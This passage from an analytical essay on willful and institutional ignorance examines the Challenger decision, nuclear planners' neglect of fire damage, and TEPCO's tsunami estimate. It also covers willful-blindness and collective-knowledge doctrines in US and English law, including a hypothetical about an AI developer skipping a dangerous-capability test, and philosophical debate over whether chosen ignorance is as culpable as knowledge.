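Vaughan calls the second part of her explanation structural secrecy. The division of work, the chain of command and reporting rules can keep anyone from seeing the whole danger, even though nobody is trying to hide it. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US patient-safety service's summary of Vaughan's book, describes the knowledge as dispersed among silos.

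In February 1985, Mulloy went to a review at Marshall with an 18-page analysis of the ring damage, which included a warning that cold made leaks more likely. By the top-level review later that month, Marshall had cut the analysis to a single chart that described the risk as acceptable and left out temperature. Senior officials can't read everything engineers write, so someone has to shorten it. But NASA's reviews had four levels, and if a doubt had a 70% chance of being reported upward at each of the three handovers, it would reach the top only about a third of the time.

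NASA also lost information through the way it classified problems. In 1982, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Managers still assumed the backup would nearly always work, and some tracking documents listed the old classification long afterward. Marshall also did not count erosion as an anomaly in its reports to Aldrich's office, so erosion was never entered in the system for tracking anomalies from flight to flight.

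In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Thiokol's Brian Russell requested closure of the erosion problem, although he was on the team still trying to solve it. When the Commission asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff entered the problem as closed five days before the launch. Mulloy called the entry a mistake and said it was why the launch constraint never came up at Challenger's final reviews.

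Structural secrecy explains only part of what happened. In August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on every earlier case of erosion. The Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight, but the briefers had concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission also criticized Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upward. That behavior is closer to concealment than to an effect of the organization's structure, although Mulloy maintained that he had told everyone.

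### Mistake or self-deception

Vaughan chose Challenger because she wanted to study an organization that had broken rules. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the Commission's report led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers". In the archives, she found that NASA had consistently followed its procedures and that the Commission had misunderstood the language its managers used. She concluded that the disaster was a mistake that the organization had systematically produced.

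Waiving a launch constraint sounds to an outsider like breaking a safety rule, but Marshall's written definition allowed it if there was good reason to think the problem would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy could follow this rule by reading it very narrowly. Rings in the nozzle joints suffered some damage on five of the next six flights, which makes his waivers seem indefensible, but the problem had not recurred if it meant a main ring failing to seal and gas eroding the backup, as in April 1985. Marshall had also strengthened the leak check that it blamed for missing the faulty ring.

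Trivers, in *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, argues instead that NASA deceived itself because it was deceiving others. After the moon landings, he writes, NASA was a five-billion-dollar bureaucracy that needed a new project, so it sold the shuttle to Congress as cheap and routine. Its leaders therefore had reason to avoid hearing their own engineers contradict that claim. Trivers bases this on Feynman's analysis, and concedes that evidence from disasters is "not yet scientific" because people study disasters in retrospect.

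Feynman's strongest evidence was that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Engineers also disagreed among themselves about the chance of main engine failure. The manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000 and Marshall's estimated 1 in 300, while NASA's management again estimated 1 in 100,000.

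Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have deceived the public by exaggerating the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming. Or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would show an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers and might be self-deception. NASA's handling of rocket failure data favors the second explanation. Louis Ullian, the safety officer for the launch range, had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought a mature design might do better, perhaps 1 in 50 or 1 in 100. NASA officials set this record aside because those rockets carried no crew, and argued that with people aboard the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". If they believed this, they had contrary evidence, a motive and a very poor reason for disregarding it, which comes close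 to Mele's conditions for self-deception.

The same description is harder to apply to the launch decision. Aldrich never heard the objection, so he could not have explained it away. Mulloy and the Thiokol managers did hear it, and they demanded more proof that the launch was unsafe than they would ordinarily have demanded that it was safe. The Commission concluded that Thiokol reversed itself to please a major customer, but Mason denied that NASA's remarks had much effect on him. Either way, describing the whole agency as having one state of mind would be a mistake.

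Trivers's explanation also does not easily account for the shuttle's software, which Feynman examined and praised. A separate group tested every program as if it were a skeptical customer, and treated each error it found as serious. The programmers worked for the same agency, under the same pressure for funds, but Feynman saw no sign that they were fooling themselves. This suggests that such pressure does not produce self-deception everywhere, and that independent testing can counter self-deception.

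### Blast without fire

The shuttle engineers measured the damage to the rings, but for decades American nuclear war planners calculated the damage from a weapon's blast and not from the fires it would start. The sociologist Lynn Eden investigated this omission in her book *Whole World on Fire* (2004). *Underestimating nuclear weapons' effects can cause tragic repetition of past errors*, a summary from CISAC, the Stanford research center where Eden worked, explains that modern weapons would usually devastate a much larger area by fire than by blast. According to a review of the book, also titled *Whole World on Fire* (2005), a single 300-kiloton weapon exploding over the Pentagon would set fire to about 45 to 60 square miles.

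Eden traces the omission to the US Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing. Officers who wanted to destroy particular factories and bases needed to know how much blast each building could withstand. They recruited experts who could tell them, and later planners routinely used the data and methods those experts produced. According to the Belfer Center's summary of the book, experts outside the military also reinforced the focus on blast over fire. Planners would have had good tables for blast but nothing comparable for fire, so fire seemed too unpredictable to include.

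In *Response to My Critics*, Eden (2006) calls this way of selecting and solving problems an organizational frame. She describes a briefing on the US nuclear war plan where officers presented the percentage of each type of target they expected to destroy. When someone asked how many people the plan would kill, the briefer replied, "What we're talking about here is counter-military operations", and went on. The question was outside the scope of the briefing, so he didn't have to conceal the number of deaths.

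Eden had found little evidence for either of the explanations that the historian Thomas Hughes suggested: that the planners thought mass fire too horrible to contemplate, or that they feared the public would find it repugnant. The planners showed no special sensitivity about fire and did not expect the public to see their calculations. Eden concedes that a study of higher-ranking officers might find more moral concern.

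Officials may also have left out fire because doing so made each weapon look less destructive, which helped to justify buying more. According to the Belfer Center's summary, the United States built far more warheads than its war plans required. But this benefit doesn't prove that anyone left out fire to get it. *Fire excluded from U.S. nuclear death estimates* quotes a passage that calls the omission deliberate, which may be partly right for the later years. By 1992 the Pentagon had physicists' predictions of fire damage and decided not to revise its war plan to use them. The omission was by then a choice, although officials may have made it because they sincerely doubted the predictions.

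The science remained in dispute. The physicists Theodore Postol and Harold Brode persuaded Eden that planners could predict fire damage about as well as blast damage, while another group of researchers thought mass fires were unpredictable. Eden openly sided with Postol and Brode but acknowledged that they might turn out to be wrong. *Whole World on Fire*, a hostile review in Physics Today, objects that specialists had long known about fire and that only a belief in conspiracy could lead Eden to think the government had deliberately left it out. But Eden's explanation doesn't require a conspiracy, because specialists can know a great deal about fire without anyone putting that knowledge into the formulas planners use.

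### The wave at Fukushima

In 2008, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) estimated how large a tsunami could hit its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the estimate reached an executive. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami of about that size flooded the plant and knocked out its power supply, and three reactors melted down.

| Height above sea level | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 5.7 m | Highest tsunami TEPCO planned for from 2002 (raised to 6.1 m in 2009) |
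| 10 m | Ground on which reactors 1 to 4 stood |
| 15.7 m | Highest level in TEPCO's 2008 estimate |
| About 15 m | Highest level the water reached around those reactors in 2011 |

The 2008 estimate relied on a government panel's 2002 judgment that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the ocean trench off Japan's northeast coast. TEPCO's engineers modeled such an earthquake off Fukushima and reported the result to Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division. In July 2008, Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method before the company built any defenses. TEPCO had built no new seawall by 2011 and gave the nuclear regulator the 15.7-meter figure only four days before the disaster.

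Japanese courts later disagreed about what the executives could have foreseen. In March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and another former executive, Ichiro Takekuro, on charges of professional negligence. It agreed with the lower courts that the panel's assessment had not been reliable enough to make the two men expect a tsunami higher than the 10-meter site. In a separate case brought by shareholders, a Tokyo court ruled in 2022 that the same assessment was credible enough that the executives should have acted, and it ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned that order in June 2025 because it thought the assessment too weak to have required urgent action.

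*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) includes Fukushima among disasters whose hazards were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon". That goes too far if it means that everyone agreed about the danger. But TEPCO had a specific reason for concern, and how much evidence it needed depended on the measure it was considering. The trial court in the criminal case reasoned that only shutting down the plant would have prevented the accident, and a shutdown takes strong evidence to justify. Fitting watertight doors around the emergency generators would have required much less evidence, whether or not the doors would have been enough to prevent the accident.

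The estimate reached Muto, who had the authority to act on it, so it was not lost to structural secrecy inside TEPCO. Unlike in the cases of deliberate avoidance, he did not refuse to investigate, and he asked outside engineers for a second opinion. That may have been sensible caution or a way to put off an expensive decision. The request alone is not enough to tell which, but the lack of any interim protection while the study continued is evidence against caution.

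### Plans and studies that replace action

A plan can also lead people to ignore a warning, because they treat the danger as dealt with. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke calls plans for disasters that nobody knows how to manage "fantasy documents". Oil companies had plans for cleaning up a huge spill in Alaskan waters before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989, but they could recover only a small part of the oil. American officials planned to move city dwellers to the countryside before a nuclear war, much as they would before a large hurricane.

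Clarke does not think the people who write such plans are necessarily lying. They often take a problem they understand, such as a small spill, and assume a much larger one will behave the same way. Their plans reassure regulators and the public, and may reassure the writers as well. An investigator can ask whether anyone has carried out the plan at anything like full scale, and whether the equipment it lists exists.

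The anthropologist Steve Rayner, in *Uncomfortable Knowledge* (2012), starts from the idea that every institution needs a simplified picture of the world in order to act. Facts that contradict the picture are uncomfortable, and Rayner describes four ways in which institutions keep them out, often without an explicit decision. (His "denial" is narrower than the contagious denial in Bénabou's model, which includes disputing a report.)

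| Strategy | What happens to the knowledge | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | People refuse to acknowledge it | A plant manager returns an engineer's report unread |
| Dismissal | They consider it but reject it as wrong or irrelevant | Thiokol disputed the measurements of how far the joint opened |
| Diversion | They start an activity that draws attention away from it | A company commissions a study so that it can postpone a decision |
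| Displacement | They manage a substitute, such as a model, instead of the problem | NASA compared erosion with a calculated limit while the joint stayed the same |

These strategies are hard to prove. Thiokol and Marshall had a real technical disagreement about the joint, and they had agreed to settle it with a further test, which they hadn't completed when Challenger flew. Displacement is probably the hardest strategy for an organization to notice in itself, because everyone is working on something that looks like the problem. Feynman pointed out that NASA's formula for erosion didn't fit the data it came from, and some measurements were twice what it predicted.

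### Most warnings come to nothing

After a disaster, an investigator can search the files for the memo that predicted it, but she may not notice the hundreds of similar memos about things that never went wrong. One senior NASA official told the Commission that the boosters had seemed among "the least worrisome things" in the shuttle program. The main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in testing and use, and if one of them had destroyed the shuttle, people would now be quoting memos about the engines instead.

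Suppose the chemical company receives 1,000 warnings, and two of them concern faults that would cause a disaster. Its engineers recognize 90 percent of the real dangers, but also raise the alarm over 5 percent of the harmless warnings. They will raise about 52 alarms, and only about one in 29 will be real. A manager who dismisses any one alarm will almost certainly be right, and she will have plenty of past false alarms to support her decision.

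She may still be wrong to dismiss them. If each disaster would cost $1 billion, responding to all 52 alarms would prevent losses of $1.8 billion on average. Shutting a plant for each alarm would be worthwhile if a shutdown cost $10 million, but not if it cost $50 million. The more harm a disaster would do, the more false alarms are worth tolerating. When shutdowns are too expensive, the company can look for a cheaper test to identify the real dangers.

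Criticism of managers is less open to the charge of hindsight when they broke a standard they had set in advance than when they merely failed to act on a warning. Before Challenger's last flight, an O-ring had lost nearly twice as much rubber as the maximum Thiokol had calculated. Boisjoly wrote in July 1985 that a similar failure in a joint between booster segments could kill a crew, so people knew of the danger before the accident.

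The evidence about temperature looks less clear without hindsight. The Commission counted damage on three of the twenty warmer flights, but it included only the joints between segments, the kind that failed on Challenger. If the nozzle joints are included, the Commission's table shows damage on ten of those flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance of damage on all four cold flights then rises from about 1 in 300 to about 1 in 11. Someone who graphed that data on the night of January 27 could reasonably have called it inconclusive. But Thiokol's engineers also had the laboratory test, and they were asking for only a delay.

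Feynman guarded better against hindsight by examining parts of the shuttle that had not failed, such as the main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. NASA originally let an engine run for only half as long as two test engines had run without failure. When cracks appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds, and later argued that only a complete break should count as a failure. Feynman found that standards had loosened for the engines as they had for the boosters.

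## When the law treats ignorance as knowledge

Most of NASA's managers did not plan to stay ignorant. Someone who does may expect the law to excuse her, since many laws apply only to people who act knowingly. But under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts treat some willfully ignorant defendants as if they knew. Courts often apply the doctrine to individuals, such as drug couriers who never looked in the suitcase. It is harder to apply to companies, or when the suspected danger is enormous but improbable.

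### A fryer from Hong Kong

The leading American case is Global-Tech v. SEB, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2011 (full text on FindLaw). SEB, a French company, held a US patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. In 1997 its American competitor Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired an attorney to check for patents but didn't tell him that the fryer was a copy. The attorney failed to find SEB's patent and wrote that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

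SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing other companies to infringe its patent. The Court held that this requires knowledge of the infringement, and SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam told it about an earlier lawsuit. But eight of the nine justices found enough evidence of willful blindness, which has two requirements:

1. The defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists.
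2. The defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

Pentalpha had researched the market and chosen to copy SEB's technology, which suggested that it recognized the invention's value. Its chief executive, John Sham, held US patents himself and knew that products made for foreign markets usually carry no US patent markings, so a fryer bought in Hong Kong would not reveal whether SEB had patented it. The strongest evidence was that Sham didn't tell the attorney about SEB's design. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, could imagine no reason for this except to prepare an excuse. When Sham was asked at trial whether the attorney would have done better knowing about the design, he answered only that patent searches aren't easy.

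The lower court had asked whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. Alito thought this test too weak, because a known risk may be small and a person can be indifferent without trying to avoid the truth. He required more for willful blindness than for recklessness or negligence. A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway, while a negligent person should have known of the risk but didn't.

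The legal doctrine of willful blindness is narrower than willful ignorance. Suppose a law makes it a crime to knowingly run a tank above 12 bar. The plant manager who asked her operators to stop sending pressure readings is willfully blind if she thought the pressure was probably above 12 bar. If she had good reason to put the chance of that at 30 percent, she is still willfully ignorant on Lynch's definition, but she probably hasn't met the Court's first requirement.

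### The courier and the admiral

American judges had used the doctrine in criminal cases long before Global-Tech. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976) concerned a man who drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana behind the back seat. A stranger in a Tijuana bar had offered him $100 to drive the car across the border. Jewell knew that the car had a secret compartment but testified that he didn't know what was in it. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him if he was ignorant only because he had consciously tried to avoid the truth. A majority of the appeals court approved the instruction, partly because drug traffickers would otherwise make sure that their drivers could truthfully deny knowing what they carried.

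Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on that court, dissented. He pointed out that the instruction didn't require the jury to find that Jewell thought the car probably contained drugs. He gave the example of a child whose mother gives him a wrapped present in Mexico. The child may decide to carry it home without finding out what it is, and he has done nothing wrong. In 2011 Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, was the only dissenter in Global-Tech. He argued that willful blindness isn't knowledge, and that judges shouldn't extend a law to a different state of mind because they consider it equally blameworthy. He also thought the doctrine unnecessary, since a jury could often infer actual knowledge from the same facts, as it might from Pentalpha's conduct.

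In *Jewell*, Kennedy preferred the definition in the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws written by the American Law Institute. Under the Code, a person knows a fact if she is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless she actually believes that it doesn't. She need not have avoided finding out, so the Code broadens the ordinary meaning of knowledge rather than accepting avoidance as a substitute for it.

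English judges speak of "blind-eye knowledge". Lord Scott, one of the House of Lords judges in *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001), explained the phrase by recalling Admiral Nelson, who put his telescope to his blind eye at the Battle of Copenhagen to avoid seeing what he knew was there. The case arose from a fire on a ship. The insurers argued that the owners had blind-eye knowledge of the master's incompetence and of defective dampers. The insurers lost because nothing showed that the owners had suspected either problem.

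| Legal test | What the defendant must have thought | Must she have avoided finding out? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Nothing, but she should have known of the risk | No |
| Recklessness | There was a substantial risk | No |
| Willful blindness in Global-Tech | The fact was highly probable | Yes, by deliberate action |
| Knowledge in the Model Penal Code | The fact was highly probable, and she did not believe the opposite | No |
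| English blind-eye knowledge | She had a firmly grounded suspicion of specific facts | Yes, but deciding not to ask is enough |

The last column matters for institutions because a company can usually stay ignorant of a hazard by doing nothing. A manager who strongly suspects high pressure and never crosses the yard to look could have blind-eye knowledge in England, but she might not be treated as knowing under Global-Tech.

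### How the doctrine works in practice

The law professor Kenneth Simons, in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, supports the doctrine in principle but concludes from hundreds of recent cases that American courts apply it badly. The courts almost never tell juries what "high probability" means. Simons argues that the drafters of the Model Penal Code must have meant more than 50 percent, since they used the weaker word "substantial" for recklessness, but a juror could easily take it to mean 20 or 40 percent. In one case, the instruction allowed the jury to convict without finding any particular level of suspicion, as long as the defendant had contrived to avoid learning all the facts.

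Courts also disagree about what counts as avoidance. The Seventh Circuit has accepted purely mental avoidance, in which a person suppresses her curiosity by an effort of will, but it has admitted that this is hard to distinguish from having no curiosity, which isn't a crime. Many courts tell juries that negligence is not enough without adding that recklessness isn't either. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, excludes defendants who were "simply negligent, careless, or foolish" but doesn't mention recklessness. When appeals courts find mistakes in these instructions, they usually uphold the conviction anyway, often because they see enough evidence of actual knowledge.

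Simons also criticizes the exception for people who believe the incriminating fact is false. Jen and Ken each carry a package and think there is a 40 percent chance it contains drugs. Both decide not to look. Jen then comes to believe there are no drugs, while Ken forms no belief. If 40 percent counts as a high probability, Ken is guilty and Jen isn't, although they took the same risk.

This exception makes self-deception a defense. A plant manager who admits to herself that the tank is probably dangerous and then avoids the gauge can be guilty, but not one who talks herself into believing it is safe. Removing the exception would not fully solve the problem, because a successful self-deceiver may no longer think the danger is probable. A prosecutor would then have to show that the manager was willfully blind earlier, or rely on a law that punishes negligence.

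In the experiments Simons reviews, ordinary people could reliably distinguish recklessness from negligence, but not knowledge from recklessness. Willful blindness lies between knowledge and recklessness, so jurors may well find it even harder to identify. Simons recommends that courts suspend the doctrine until someone tests whether jurors can apply it consistently, or at least limit it to people who had a highly culpable reason for not looking. He concedes that judges might respond by quietly loosening the definition of knowledge, which would only hide the problem.

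### Adding up what employees know

An American company is ordinarily responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. If the crime requires knowledge, prosecutors must find one employee who had it. This is hard when the work is divided, as in Hyska's example of the drug company whose spokesperson called a pill safe without having seen the tests. She didn't knowingly say anything false, and the directors who had seen the tests didn't make the statement.

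Some courts have filled this gap with the collective knowledge doctrine, which holds that a company knows the sum of what its employees know. Its best-known source is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a single teller several checks, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank did not report these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after receiving a grand jury subpoena.

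The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank but acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers. The verdicts could be read to mean that the bank was guilty of something no employee had done.

Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, doubt that reading. To be guilty, the bank had to have broken the law willfully, which requires more than knowledge. As evidence of willfulness, the appeals court cited a head teller who had received a memo about the rule, knew that the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". One person's knowledge and intent may therefore have been enough to decide the case. Nyquist and colleagues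 work for a law firm and welcome limits on corporate liability, but the passage they rely on weakens the case as a precedent for convicting a company when no single employee is guilty.

Later courts have mostly refused to go further. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the government accused a contractor of seeking payment while knowingly breaking its promises about conflicts of interest. The jury found for the government after the trial judge gave a collective knowledge instruction. The appeals court threw out the $6.49 million verdict (Gibson Dunn, 2011) and ordered a new trial. It held that the False Claims Act, which penalizes fraud against the government, doesn't allow a plaintiff to piece together guilty knowledge from innocent "scraps" held by officials who may never have been in contact.

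English law is at least as strict. In *Stanford International Bank v. HSBC* (2021), the Court of Appeal considered a claim by the liquidators of a bank that Allen Stanford had used for a Ponzi scheme, leaving it with debts of more than $5 billion. They accused HSBC, where the bank had held accounts, of dishonestly helping Stanford. They couldn't name anyone at HSBC who had known of or suspected the fraud, so they proposed to add together what different employees knew. They argued that banks would otherwise have a reason to scatter information so that nobody understood it. The court replied that the states of mind of innocent people can't be combined to establish dishonesty, and that running a bank so badly that nobody notices a fraud is negligence.

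The liquidators' argument about incentives is good, but it didn't fit their own case well, because they had expressly declined to allege that HSBC's directors and compliance officers generally didn't care whether the bank served fraudsters. American courts have suggested that they might treat a company differently if it deliberately divided up information. In that case, at least one person would have decided to keep the others ignorant, although she might not have suspected any specific crime.

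### A gas company and a change of policy

The prosecution of the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) raised the question of whether a company can break the law willfully when no single employee does. A PG&E gas pipeline had exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010, killing eight people. Prosecutors told a grand jury that it could charge the company with willful safety violations based on the actions of all its employees. In 2015, a federal court refused PG&E's request to dismiss the charges.

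Some lawyers took this as approval of "collective intent". According to Nyquist and colleagues, the ruling was narrower. PG&E had a specific legal duty to act, "willful" could mean something less than an intention to break the law, and there was evidence that employees had known of the duty and disregarded it. At trial, the judge told the jury that it could find that the company had acted willfully only if a particular employee had acted willfully. The jury convicted PG&E of several violations under this stricter instruction.

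The US Justice Department has since moved away from collective theories. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of its Criminal Division, said prosecutors enforcing the law against foreign bribery should concentrate on individual misconduct. In December he and Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they could also charge an individual whose conduct was fairly attributable to it, though Galeotti allowed for exceptions.

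In March 2026 Nyquist and colleagues judged that the policy might change little in practice, because courts had rarely let collective knowledge decide a criminal case. They also warned companies that a later administration could reverse the policy in time to prosecute conduct from this one, and that prosecutors might treat a company's internal divisions as a deliberate way of avoiding knowledge. But while the policy lasts, a company faces less risk of federal prosecution when knowledge of a danger is split among employees who each know only a part that looks harmless.

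### How easily the pieces fit together

Mihailis Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, argues that both approaches confuse information with knowledge. If someone hands you $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96, you have enough information to work out whether you have five dollars, but you don't know that you have only $4.94 until you add it up. Looking for a single employee who knew leaves out information that the company could easily have combined, while adding up everything its employees know treats the company as if it had already combined it all, however difficult that was.

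The difference can be large. Suppose three engineers at the chemical company each start by putting the chance that a tank design is flawed at 5 percent. Each then finds a different, independent sign that is five times as likely if the design is flawed as if it is sound. Each engineer should now put the chance of a flaw at about 21 percent, but someone who had all three signs should put it at about 87 percent. The company's files therefore support the belief that a flaw is highly probable, although nobody there holds it.

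Diamantis proposes a sliding test based on how much effort the company would have needed to manage the information and how obvious the conclusion was, judged by what similar companies would have made of the same information. Under this test, the company knew if the three engineers share an office and its competitors hold weekly meetings to compare such signs. It probably didn't know if the signs lay in thousands of reports from different countries. Nobody compared temperature with O-ring damage before the Challenger launch, but doing so would have taken only a few hours, so the comparison would score low on effort.

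This is a more sensible way to judge a company than either extreme, and it gives companies a reason to organize what they have. Its weakness is that it compares a company with similar ones. If a whole industry avoids putting its evidence together, whether from contagious denial or by agreement, no single firm looks unusual. The test also does little about evidence a company never collected. The three engineers' employer could have avoided the legal problem by never asking them to inspect the tank.

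### Directors who never hear about the danger

In company law, courts instead consider whether directors tried to make sure that bad news would reach them. The rule comes from Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. In the 1996 Caremark case, shareholders sued after their health-care company paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting such problems to the board. Under later decisions, directors break this duty if they don't try to create such a system, or if they create one and consciously fail to monitor it.

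For years, shareholders almost never won such claims, because they had to show bad faith rather than carelessness. Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) made the duty look more serious. Listeria in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream had killed three people. The directors argued that the company followed food regulations and that managers briefed them on operations. But the board had no food safety committee and no regular procedure for discussing the subject, and managers had not passed on repeated warnings about contamination. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the lawsuit to proceed because food safety was the most important risk for a company that sold only ice cream.

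A Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX airplane had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, that the board didn't regularly discuss it, and that after the first crash the directors treated the matter mainly as a public relations problem. The court allowed the main claims against the directors to proceed, and the parties settled for $237.5 million. The Blue Bell case also settled. In both cases, the courts had provisionally assumed that the shareholders' allegations were true, so neither decision established what the directors had done.

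The oversight duty reaches some cases that willful blindness doesn't. Blue Bell's board failed in this duty by having no way to hear about contamination, so shareholders didn't have to show that any director thought the ice cream was probably contaminated. But the duty protects the company and its shareholders, not the people who ate the ice cream. A board can satisfy it with a reporting system that works badly, as long as the directors made an honest effort. Delaware courts have also been reluctant to apply it to business risks that involve no breach of law, so a board that knowingly accepts a small chance of a catastrophe may be safe from this kind of lawsuit if no law forbids the risk.

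### A probable fact and an improbable disaster

The doctrine of willful blindness works best for facts that already exist and that someone could check, such as whether a car contains drugs or a fryer has a patent. Some questions about catastrophic risk are of this kind. Suppose a law forbids knowingly releasing an AI model that can guide a novice through making a deadly virus. The head of research at an AI company thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a model the company is about to release can do this, and she cancels the test that would settle the question. If she is also responsible for the release, she meets both of the Supreme Court's requirements.

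Now suppose she thinks the model probably can't do this, but that releasing it carries a 5 percent chance of a disaster that would kill a million people, or 50,000 deaths on average. She again cancels a study that would tell her more, but the doctrine no longer covers her. Five percent isn't a high probability. The disaster would also be a result of her decision, not an existing fact about the model, and Simons notes that courts haven't applied willful blindness to results such as deaths. The doctrine is more likely to apply to a courier who is 80 percent sure that his suitcase contains marijuana.

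A prosecutor might treat the risk itself as the known fact, arguing that the defendant was nearly certain there was a 5 percent chance of disaster. This turns the case into one of recklessness, and a jury might well call a 5 percent chance of a million deaths substantial. But federal criminal laws rarely use a recklessness standard, and recklessness covers only risks the defendant is aware of. State homicide laws do punish extreme recklessness, but prosecutors could bring a homicide charge only after people had died.

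The doctrine also fits poorly when someone avoids learning how large a risk is. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being a dangerous type, which would cause a disaster with a probability of 10 percent. If it is not that type, the probability is one in 10,000. The overall risk is about 1 percent, nearly all of it from the dangerous type. The developer has good reason to run a test that would identify the type, but skipping the test would not be willful blindness, because the model is probably not the dangerous type.

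One solution would be to lower the required probability as the possible harm grows. The threshold might be 80 percent for a suspicious suitcase and 1 percent for a disaster that could kill a million people. A careful person decides when to investigate this way, but it would make a poor criminal law. Nobody could say in advance which suspicions were serious enough, and almost any worry about human extinction would qualify. Companies would have another reason to discourage employees from writing down estimates, since an email estimating the risk at 2 percent could become evidence of a crime.

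A law could avoid these difficulties by requiring companies to test for specified dangers whether or not anyone suspects them. The PG&E prosecution depended on such duties, since federal law already required the company to take particular steps to keep its pipelines safe. When a company has such a duty, a prosecutor can start with the missing test and doesn't have to prove what anyone thought it would show.

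## Whether chosen ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge

A law can require testing regardless of what anyone suspected, but judging how much blame people deserve requires considering what they suspected. Courts that punish willful blindness as if it were knowledge usually assume that the two are equally blameworthy. The philosophers Douglas Husak and Craig Callender named this the equal culpability thesis.

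*Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (Sarch, 2019) describes the chief executive of a carmaker who suspects, correctly, that his managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never to mention the subject again. According to the thesis, he is as culpable as an otherwise identical executive who knows about the faking.

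We have to compare someone who chose ignorance with someone who knew but was otherwise exactly like him, because some people who know about a crime deserve little blame. For example, a secretary may knowingly help with a fraud because her boss bullies her. A slightly careless accountant might deserve as much blame as she does, but that wouldn't make carelessness as bad as knowledge.

### Greed and fear

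Suppose three managers run identical plants, each with a tank at an unsafe 14 bar. Nora reads the gauge and keeps her tank in service because she wants a bonus. Paul wants the same bonus. He thinks the pressure is probably too high and avoids the gauge, but he would keep the tank in service even if he read it. Leila has the same suspicion and also avoids the gauge, but she doesn't care about the bonus. A burst tank killed her brother, and she can't bear to learn that her operators are in the same danger. If she knew, she would shut the tank down at once.

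Paul seems about as blameworthy as Nora, since his ignorance makes no difference to what he does. Leila seems less blameworthy than either, but she isn't blameless, because she could have asked her deputy to read the gauge. If that is right, the thesis doesn't hold for everyone who is willfully ignorant. Sarch and Wieland both accept this, but they disagree about why the thesis holds for some people.

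Sarch starts from the principle that, other things being equal, a wrongdoer is more culpable the more confident she is of the fact that makes her act wrong. An arsonist who is fairly sure someone is inside a building is more culpable than one who thinks it barely possible, so Paul deserves less blame than Nora for keeping his tank in service. But people who realize their plans endanger others have a duty to look into the danger, and Paul broke that duty while Nora did not. Breaking it can add enough blame to make up the difference. How much it adds depends on how easily he could have found out, whether he consciously decided not to, and his reasons.

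In *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine*, Sarch (2017) defends only a limited version of the thesis that willful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, one that depends on a duty to investigate. This version doesn't cover people like Patty, a mother who has just reconciled with her adult son after his years of trouble with the law. He asks her to drive a sealed crate across town. She worries that it contains something illegal, but she doesn't look inside because her mistrust would end the reconciliation. The crate contains drugs. Sarch thinks Patty's reason for not looking isn't bad enough to make her as culpable as someone who knows.

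Wieland objects that Sarch doesn't explain why these particular factors matter, and proposes comparing people's motives instead of adding one kind of blame to another. Wieland's *Responsibility for strategic ignorance* also makes blame depend on how much moral concern a person has. On this approach, Paul is as culpable as Nora simply because his motive is as bad as hers.

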